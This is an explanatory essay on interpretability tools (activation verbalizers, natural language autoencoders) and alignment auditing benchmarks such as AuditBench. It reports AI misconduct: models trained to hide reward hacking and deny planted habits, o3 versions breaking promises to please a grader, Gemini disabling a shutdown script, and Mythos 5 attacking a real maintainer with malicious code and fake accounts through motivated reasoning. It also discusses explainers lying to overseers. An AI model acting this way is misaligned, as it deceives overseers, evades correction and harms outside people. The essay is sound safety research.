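However, Qwen could get most of its score without the patched activation. When trained on only the rest of the question, it still scored 59.9%, more than Llama scored with the activation. Qwen could apparently predict much of the result from the sentence and from how it tends to respond to such sentences.

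A similar shortcut may explain a larger gap in another of their tests. The researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "The answer is B", and asked how the subject's answer would change without it. Qwen's predictions of its own answers were exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama. But a copy of Qwen can do well on this test by answering the question itself. Its predictions would help someone who wants to know how Qwen will behave, but they would reveal little about how Qwen arrives at its answers.

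Both explainers in these tests have about eight billion parameters, so the evidence that a relative can beat a stronger model comes from the feature descriptions, mainly from the 70B model's poor results on whole activations.

### From answering questions to writing freely

Whole activations are what an activation verbalizer has to describe, one token at a time.

The main difficulty is finding training data, since nobody can look up what an activation means. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed a solution called LatentQA. They gave the subject an instruction, recorded its activations in the conversation that followed, and trained another model to answer questions about those activations, with the correct answers based on the instruction. In one example, the user asked for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct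 answer mentions quantum paradoxes.

Karvonen and colleagues call models of this kind activation oracles. They found that an oracle answers better if it is first trained on a more general task, such as taking an activation from ordinary text and writing out the words that came before it. Researchers can generate unlimited examples of that task without knowing what any activation means.

An oracle can answer a specific question, but the question may suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the subject thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess yes without reading anything in the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained some oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower their scores by ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a conversation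 on bypassing electronic locks, invented an unrelated story about a memorable brand name.

Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder, needs neither questions nor correct answers. It works in four steps:

1. The subject model processes some text, and the researchers record its activation *h* at one token in one layer.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the subject, receives *h* in the place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
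3. The reconstructor, a copy of the subject's layers up to the one that produced *h*, reads only those paragraphs and produces its own version of the activation, *ĥ*.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*, and rewards the verbalizer for writing paragraphs that make this possible.

The researchers measure success by comparing the rebuilding error with the error from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

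fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and rebuilding from the text gives an error of 3, the fraction is 0.7. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The verbalizer learned to write readable English in a separate stage before the main training. An untrained copy of the subject writes nonsense when given one of its own later activations in place of a word, because it has never received one that way. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This stage gave a fraction of only 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's wording close to the style it had learned. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers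 drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving.

### Why good rebuilding does not prove the text true

Suppose the subject is processing "The capital of Texas is", and the verbalizer copies out those words. The reconstructor consists of the subject's own lower layers, so it can process the same words and reproduce nearly the same activation. But the reader would learn nothing about the model that was not already in the prompt.

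Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise this problem. They limit the verbalizer to fewer than 500 tokens and use activations from longer texts, so it cannot copy everything, though it sometimes quotes whole sentences. They also tested whether the verbalizer was using a private code by paraphrasing its paragraphs, shuffling them and translating them into French. The rebuilding got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words probably carries most of the information.

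Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a readable description can identify an activation even if it is wrong about what the activation does. In their example, a verbalizer writes that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the mention of those words alone. If so, removing the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would leave the reconstruction just as accurate.

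That is an extreme case, since most clauses will change the rebuilt activation at least a little. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, the training rewards a clause for moving *ĥ* closer to *h*, whether or not the clause is true.

The available measurements suggest that rebuilding penalises false claims only weakly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text from the verbalizer's paragraphs. Deleting a true claim harmed the rebuilding more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the text's topic harmed it more than deleting an unrelated one, though both differences were noisy. The verbalizer's rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, when a strong penalty should have lowered it.

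Interventions provide the best evidence that verbalizations can be right about the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the verbalizer wrote about a rabbit, as though the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the verbalizer's text and changed related words to match. They rebuilt an activation from the original text and another from the edited text, then added the difference to the model's activation. In about half the attempts, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

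Šekrst and Geld accept that experiments like this show that the activation affects the output, but they object that the proof came from the experiment rather than the rebuilding score. They also doubt how much some interventions prove. In another test, the subject had to give an odd number, although a line of code in its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalization made odd answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text had captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may have worked like a new instruction, and that the state could be a representation of the task rather than a belief.

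Their criticism seems right about the training signal. Verbalizations can still be useful, because one that contains a false clause may also contain a true one that researchers would not have thought of. But a claim about what an activation does needs its own experiment, even if the activation can be reconstructed accurately from the text.

Another method builds such a test into each description. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, generate candidate phrases, such as "black hole", and work out what activation each phrase produces in the subject. They rank the phrases by how well those activations match the one they want to explain. Because every phrase has its own activation, a researcher can replace one concept with another and see whether the model's answer shifts in the expected direction, as it did in their tests.

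This method often fails because the right phrase isn't on its list of candidates. When Gong and colleagues added the correct phrase to the list, it ranked among the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the version of the method. Without that addition, it did so in 23% to 62% of cases. The method also produces only names of concepts, so it cannot show that a model is softening bad news or has changed its conclusion.

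### What verbalizers recover and what they invent

Verbalizers are more reliable about themes than about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one verbalizer's output had the right topic but included a false claim that the passage mentioned a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims that a verbalizer repeats at several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found these patterns in claims about the input text, which anyone can check, and the patterns may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

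In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether verbalizers reveal information that the subject model holds but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen answered from either the text or a verbalizer's descriptions of four to eight of Qwen's activations at random points in the text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried for each question. Its activations evidently held information that it did not use when asked directly.

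Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, was much more accurate from the text alone. But Opus was answering a question about the writer. An investigator of Qwen would want to know whether Qwen had inferred, for example, that an essay's author speaks Korean, and Opus's answer doesn't show that. Reading Qwen's activations can provide evidence about it.

Other questions were harder. One test marked the correct option with a black square in 30 multiple-choice questions, then marked a wrong option in a final question. If Qwen chose the wrong answer, a judge had to tell from a verbalization whether the mark had influenced it. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and changes to the method did not help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in a different situation. They cite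 Karvonen and colleagues, who similarly found that several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

All the test scores improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the rebuilding kept improving, but the verbalizations became less useful for judging a book's period and less likely to name a sensible technique behind an answer to a mathematics problem. This is direct evidence that rebuilding can improve without the text becoming more useful. The mathematics score is a weak measure of truth, because the judge only checked whether the technique was plausible for the problem, not whether Qwen had used it.

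Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding 50 rounds of training in which a judge rewarded true statements about the input and penalised false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer became vague and hedged its claims. The judge could check claims only against the input text, so this training did not directly penalise false claims about the subject's reasoning.

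Mossing works at Anthropic and helped develop the original method. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern Denmark tested the method independently on four open models. They combined activations in ways the verbalizers had not seen in training. For an analogy such as "Chicago is to Illinois as Houston is to Texas", they added the activations for "Illinois" and "Houston", subtracted the one for "Chicago", and gave the result to the verbalizer.

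The verbalizer named the missing fourth word in 80% to 87% of its descriptions when the activations came from the words themselves. It almost never mentioned the word the researchers had subtracted. Even in analogies where the third word alone was never enough to suggest the answer, the verbalizer named the fourth word 77% to 82% of the time. These results are hard to explain unless the verbalizer was reading the combined activation, because there was no text from which it could have guessed the answer.

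### Using a verbalizer on a finetuned model

Developers often finetune a model (train it further for a new purpose), and training a new verbalizer for every version would be expensive. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that a verbalizer still works on lightly finetuned versions of its original subject. Rebuilding quality fell noticeably only for the largest of the four models, Llama-3.3-70B. This fits the results of Li and colleagues, since light finetuning leaves most activations close to where they were.

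The team also verbalized the difference between the two versions' activations. Other researchers had finetuned 20 copies of each original model to conceal a secret word, and the team recovered the word in most cases. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the finetuned model did not have to write anything. When finetuning had made a model misbehave broadly, the verbalizers did better than a method without access to the model's internals, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing two models.

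### Which reader for which explanation

A small trained explainer makes the most sense for labeling, because the task is repetitive and there are hundreds of thousands of neurons or features to cover. If it reads directions instead of example texts, it should be a close relative of the model it explains. A stronger model may still write a better label for a difficult feature by running experiments on it. None of these studies compared a trained relative with a frontier agent on the same features, so it is unclear how often the agent would be worth the extra cost.

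Strong general models are better suited to explaining the role of a circuit component or investigating a whole model, because that work requires thinking of competing explanations and designing interventions to distinguish them, which a verbalizer doesn't do. A copy or close relative of the model being studied is currently better at reading the content of a single activation, provided that people treat its descriptions as hypotheses. A strong model could then design experiments to test them.

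Training a relative to read activations requires access to the subject's internals. Outsiders usually don't have that access for the leading commercial models, but the companies that build them do, and they can always make a copy of even their strongest model.

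## Do the explanations help people find behaviour hidden in a model?

An auditor wants to know whether a model has a habit or goal that its developers did not intend. For most models nobody knows, so researchers create test cases with a known answer. One team trains a hidden habit or goal into a model, and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. The first team can then score the second team's report as right or wrong.

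Suppose the planted habit is to recommend Texan companies and deny doing so. The second team might question the model, search its training data, or read the labels of neurons that fire when someone asks for business advice. A simulation score measures how well the label "Texan companies" predicts one neuron's activations. The audit tests whether an auditor notices that label among thousands of others, suspects favouritism and thinks of a question that would expose it. She might overlook an accurate label, and a wrong one, such as "cattle ranching", might still lead her to ask about Texas, so the audit tests whether explanations are useful and only indirectly whether they are faithful.

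### From human teams to agents

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how its training graded answers, and to conceal that objective. Three of four human teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). Four teams are too few to show how much access to the model's internals helped, since a team can also succeed through skill or luck. The teams also couldn't try again with different tools, because by then they knew the answer.

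Researchers can restart an agent from scratch as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an investigator agent that played the same game. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used the interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by asking the model a few questions.

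The agent identified the hidden goal in 13% of runs. A common problem was that it stuck to an early hypothesis. Anthropic raised the success rate to 42% by running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time. So if the pool was that large, recognising the right finding among the wrong ones was probably difficult too.

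Anthropic found that interpretability tools and the search tool for training data were key to winning the game. This supports using internals, but the researchers had used the same game while developing the agent, so its success rates may be higher than on an unfamiliar model. Searching the training data also helps a lot, because the data may describe the planted behaviour outright. In a later test with a deliberately misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text. These agents did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the training data.

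Another of Anthropic's agents relied on hundreds of conversations with each model. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged. The two agents were looking for different behaviours, so this result doesn't show that conversation works better than the investigator's tools.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test that allows a direct comparison. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

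Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each model, 56 in all. Two versions learned the behaviour from 3,000 example conversations, and two learned it from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The weaker method only gave the model examples of answers that revealed nothing, while the stronger one also penalised confessions. In their blog post, they report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this step, and on about 2% after the stronger method.

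The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the subject model, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. At the end of each audit, the agent submitted up to ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if a judge found the planted behaviour among them. This standard is generous because a human auditor would have to follow up every guess. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

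With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, mostly on behaviours such as flattery that show up in ordinary conversation. The researchers then tried five white-box tools, which read or change the subject's activations. The table shows how many percentage points these tools added to the success rate on average.

| The model learned the behaviour from | Weaker training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
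|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | +0.9 | −3.8 |

The gains and losses almost cancel out, but much of the loss comes from steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour in a chosen way. With a steering vector for honesty, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%, because the subject's answers often included false admissions of faults, which the agent then investigated. The other four tools averaged about three points above chat alone. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, were among the best, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little.

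The most successful tools were black-box, meaning they used only the subject's text. One made the subject continue raw text outside any conversation, another made it write the user's next message, and a third supplied the opening words of its answer. These tools did no better than chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself, but the agent's success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0% when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all.

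Access to a model's internals sometimes determined whether the agent found a behaviour. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed it features about AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with activation oracles. Two of the black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 each.

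No white-box tool helped with the models that praised Anthropic researchers. A tool that made the models write the user's next message revealed the behaviour, because they wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with weaker training against confession.

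The comparison may be somewhat unfair to three white-box tools, the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle, because they read activations from 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts mentioned working at Anthropic, the activations may have contained no sign of the habit. The result is therefore better evidence about these tools than about internals in general.

### Good evidence, poorly used

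The agent often made poor use of its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it. When it could choose the opening words of the subject's answer, it often picked words the subject would probably have said anyway.

Some tools distracted the agent from things it would otherwise have found. One tool supplied summaries of conversations between the subject and Petri, a separate auditing agent. Agents that read these summaries questioned the subject about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries found a model's concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for agents without them.

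Other agents received the right evidence but didn't understand what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder revealed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Agents also misread black-box evidence. In one case, the model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

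Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They expect it may narrow as agents improve, which seems likely, since a better investigator should at least use the tools it has. But they varied the tools while keeping the same investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. AuditBench therefore doesn't show how much a stronger investigator would gain from access to internals.

### Choosing neurons by their descriptions

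Shone and Dunlap relied less on an investigator's judgement. They had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons in open models, using the automated descriptions and other evidence of what each neuron does. They then tested the chosen neurons as detectors and steering vectors.

Trained classifiers usually detected harmful text better than the neurons did, but the neurons need no labelled examples. An auditor could set up a detector for a kind of harm as soon as she thought of it, and train a better one later if it proved useful.

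The neurons did better at steering, in which a researcher adds a neuron's fixed list of numbers to the residual stream herself. For example, adding the imaginary state neuron's list throughout a conversation should make the model bring up governors and senators. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, the chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

In 2023, by contrast, Huang and colleagues found that patching neurons chosen from GPT-4's descriptions mostly had no more effect than patching random ones. But Huang's team had only descriptions of what activated each neuron, while Shone and Dunlap also knew which words each neuron promoted. Steering also lets a researcher strengthen a neuron's activation, whereas patching only replaces one natural activation with another. Still, the new result shows that people can choose neurons by what they mean and get a useful effect.

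Shone and Dunlap also compared every neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original to find what finetuning had changed. Some of their models had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The researchers identified neurons behind the trained behaviours and built auditing methods that find such behaviours from the weights. These methods are especially useful for backdoors, because an auditor who only chats with the model could ask thousands of questions without hitting the trigger.

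They found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so descriptions written for the original model should still apply to many neurons in the finetuned one. But the method requires the original model for comparison, as does the one that Blasi Núñez and colleagues used to recover secret words from differences in activations.

Shone and Dunlap's other case study concerns "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They examined publicly available models that had been trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how. An auditor who relied on a quiz would see a low score and conclude that the knowledge was gone. The case is also unusual because nobody planted the hidden knowledge as a test, and it remained in the models even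 though the developers had tried to remove it.

### Why a planted behaviour may be easier to find

Most of the evidence comes from behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into models, usually with a short course of finetuning on one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. Earlier work showed that simple interpretability techniques could reveal what documents some models had been trained on. A behaviour that developed gradually through training on many different tasks might be spread more widely and leave no such trace.

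Planting a behaviour also helps black-box tools find it. On AuditBench's document-trained models, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time with the tool that continued raw text, probably because the model reproduced material like the documents that had taught it the behaviour. The tool helped only modestly on models trained on conversations, and those gains largely disappeared after the stronger training against confession. A model that developed a habit without any documents describing it would have no such material to reproduce.

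A natural habit could be easier to find in other ways, for example if nobody trained the model to deny it. But researchers don't know which of AuditBench's four kinds of training is most like the way a future frontier model would acquire a bad habit. This matters because average success across all tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest kind to 22.2% on the hardest.

Every model in AuditBench also has a planted behaviour to find, whereas a real auditor has to consider that a model may be fine. A tool that makes every model look as if it hides something would be worse than no tool, but AuditBench gives no credit for avoiding false alarms. It may even count a true discovery as a failure, because Llama has quirks that nobody planted.

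In January 2026, Anthropic reported an audit that did include benign models. A person working with an auditing agent flagged all three models trained to sabotage the company and neither of the two benign ones. This is encouraging, but the test was small enough that someone who knew three of the five models were trained to sabotage and guessed at random would be right one time in ten. The researchers also hadn't trained those three models to hide what they were doing.

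### Should usefulness be the test?

Two of the largest interpretability teams have decided to judge their tools by whether they help with problems like these. In December 2025, Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and their colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

One research team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a few features. The error shrank, but the team couldn't say what that improvement was good for. They learned more by trying the features on practical tasks. They had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. The features were useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for, including a hidden goal.

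The team now recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for the real aim, and trying the simplest method first. One of their examples supports working with a model's internals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had often recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

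In another example, the simplest method was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion about which instruction took priority. When the team told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to explain fully how networks work, and now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that auditors may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6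 Sol's. Another is that Claude and other systems have already misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

AuditBench ranked black-box tools highest, but it tested them on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model whose planted habits show up in what it writes. Given Lindsey's first reason, these tools could lose their advantage on a model that does more of its reasoning internally.

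Some researchers think the change of direction is a mistake. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to do so. The DeepMind team concedes this might be right and wants part of the field to continue with open-ended work, but thinks researchers already do more of it than its value justifies because they enjoy it.

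*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection. White-box tools take a lot of work to build and have to compete with prompting methods that don't require that work, so the research that continues is whatever beat the benchmark, even if it explained nothing. This could happen with AuditBench, because its scores don't show whether a feature's label was correct. The DeepMind team's advice partly answers the objection, because the team also counts a test of understanding as a suitable task, such as using an explanation to make a surprising prediction about a model and then checking it.

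Cammarata thinks the older aim of full reverse-engineering looks more promising than it did. If he is right that most neurons are readable, agents could trace circuits and test explanations across a whole network, at a scale human researchers never could. This would remove one obstacle, but the DeepMind team also made its choice for practical reasons. It thinks very capable AI could arrive fairly soon, and partial understanding has already proved useful.

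When an audit finds nothing, even better auditing tools cannot establish whether the model is harmless or the auditor missed something. A complete and correct account of the network, which is the older aim, could settle this because it would include any hidden goal.

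## Could the explaining model mislead the people who rely on it?

An audit can also find no problems because the explainer misreported what it saw. If an explainer labels a neuron that responds to safety tests "exam questions and quizzes", the label could be an honest error, an invention, an attempt to please a grader or a deliberate lie, and it would look the same in each case.

### Four routes to one false label

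If every excerpt the explainer received was a multiple-choice safety test, "exam questions" was a reasonable label for the neuron. An honest error like this comes from missing evidence, so it should disappear once the explainer sees some ordinary quizzes that don't activate the neuron. Other explainers given the same excerpts will tend to make the same mistake. Over thousands of labels, such mistakes shouldn't favour any particular conclusion.

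The explainer may instead have written a confident label for excerpts that had no clear pattern. Training that rewards complete, fluent answers and rarely rewards "I can't tell" could cause this. Invented details often change when the explainer tries again. If the explainer is an agent, its log will also contain no experiment that supports them, as with Claude's remark that a head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense".

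An explainer may also write what it predicts a grader will score highly. If its training rewarded high detection scores, it could learn to produce familiar, slightly broad labels instead of more accurate ones. Those labels would do well on detection but worse on tests the explainer wasn't trained for. They would also change if the explainer's prediction of what the grader rewards changed.

An explainer deceives deliberately when it works out that a neuron detects safety tests but labels it as something else to serve a goal, such as preserving a model's ability to recognise tests. Its errors would then cluster on the neurons that matter to that goal. An explainer that is right about thousands of neurons for food and sport but wrong about most of those for oversight deserves suspicion. A single false label proves very little, because a careful deceiver would choose one that looks like an honest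 error. *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín, 2025) showed that models told to deceive could write feature labels that misled an overseeing model and still scored well.

### Overstated results

There is little direct evidence of how often explaining models mislead people without being told to. Most of what follows therefore comes from similar tasks, such as machine-learning research, where an agent also runs experiments on a model and reports what it found.

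*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the agents had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. Their write-ups overstated the results.

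This probably also applies to agents that investigate circuits or whole models, because a report leaves more room for exaggeration than a three-word label. For example, a final report could easily present one of HyVE's tentative explanations as confirmed.

Overstatement would also be harder to notice in interpretability. Epoch AI could compare each write-up with a measured gain in performance, but there is usually no such measurement for a description of what an attention head does. We also can't tell from this finding why the agents overstated their results. They may have misread the results, or their training may have taught them that graders prefer good news.

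### Following the grader

A model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries to get high marks will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of one training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos.

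In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers could then measure how strongly the model sided with the grader:

gap = (rate of an action when the grader wants it and the developers don't) − (rate when the developers want it and the grader doesn't)

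They needed the reversal because a model that learns only what the grader likes may generalize that preference to everyone else. It would then follow the grader's preference while trying to serve its users.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run.

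Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. When they tried the method on models trained to please a known authority, it usually identified that authority, although a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four tests.

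The results cover mainly coding tasks and unreleased versions of an older model. Still, this habit is likely in coding because a program marks every answer by a fixed rule, and automated labelling is marked the same way. Choi and colleagues' explainer learned its scoring model's preferences, good or bad, and Bazzani and Mossing's verbalizer learned to hedge in response to its judge. Both could have happened without the model intending anything.

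Reading an explainer's written reasoning would not reliably expose this habit. In tests designed to elicit it, the o3 versions mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so they took some of those actions without mentioning graders. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

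Asking the explainer about its aims has the same weakness. Some models recognised a stated conflict between grader and user as a test, and one chose the user because it expected graders to reward that choice. Researchers could instead use the documents to teach one copy of an explainer that graders like broad labels and users like narrow ones, and teach another copy the reverse. If each copy produces the labels it was taught graders like, the explainer is writing for the grader, whatever it reports about its aims.

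### Dishonesty in a difficult task

The clearest recent case of a strong model deceiving people occurred in a July 2026 cybersecurity test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

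Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of UK AISI's 43 runs with it.

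The fake accounts were deliberate deception in the ordinary sense, but the model's reasoning about the maintainer is more relevant to explanations. Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model had good grounds for this belief. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation and added to the model's summary of its earlier work up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person.

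After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted them in the model's answers. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human developer who uses such assistants would have the same file. All the invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability does not explain the pattern.

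Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and think the model was probably trying to complete the task. It lies between invention and deception, because a model can reason its way to a convenient conclusion without planning to lie. An agent that explains circuits could reason similarly when an ablation has no effect. The ablated component may be a backup, like one of the heads in Llama-3-8B's arithmetic circuit, or the hypothesis may be wrong. The agent could always choose the backup explanation in order to finish the task.

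Researchers could test for biased reasoning by giving an explainer ambiguous results from networks with known answers. An unbiased explainer that makes mistakes should sometimes keep a false hypothesis and sometimes reject a true one. If nearly all its errors favor the hypothesis it already holds, its reasoning is biased. A fresh copy of the explainer could also review the evidence, since Mythos 5 often judged the attack correctly when it was not carrying it out. The copy should not be given the original's long record of work, because Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this.

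The institute built 100 simulated challenges and tested eight models on them, six of which tried in some runs to deliver an attack on someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, although Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated, which may have affected its behaviour. Four other models did so in 0.3% to 8% of runs, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

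All these tests involved hacking, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence on how far the findings extend to other work. Labelling a neuron from a few excerpts takes one step and offers little reason to cheat. A long audit with failed experiments and pressure to find something resembles the tests more closely, though inventing support for a hypothesis is much milder than attacking a stranger.

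Tests closer to interpretability are more reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. Two of the models frequently refused to help, but users can at least see a refusal. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports that another study of four Claude models, including a preview version of Mythos, also found no unprompted sabotage.

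### Would an explainer have a reason to lie?

An explaining model that deceives people risks being caught, and it would gain almost nothing by mislabeling one of GPT-2's neurons. GPT-2 is too weak to advance a stronger model's plans, and no developer will retrain a frontier model because of what GPT-2 does. This argument implies that explaining models are safest when they explain much weaker models, which is how people mostly use them now. When a label for a small, unrelated model turns out to be wrong, there is therefore good reason to suspect honest error or invention before deception.

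The explainer may again have a reason to lie if it shares its training with the subject. If the subject is an earlier version of the explainer, a fault found in the subject will prompt the developers to look for the same fault in the explainer and train it away. Shared values could have the same effect even if the explainer isn't trying to protect itself. If both models favour Texan companies, the explainer might not consider that preference worth reporting, or might want to preserve it.

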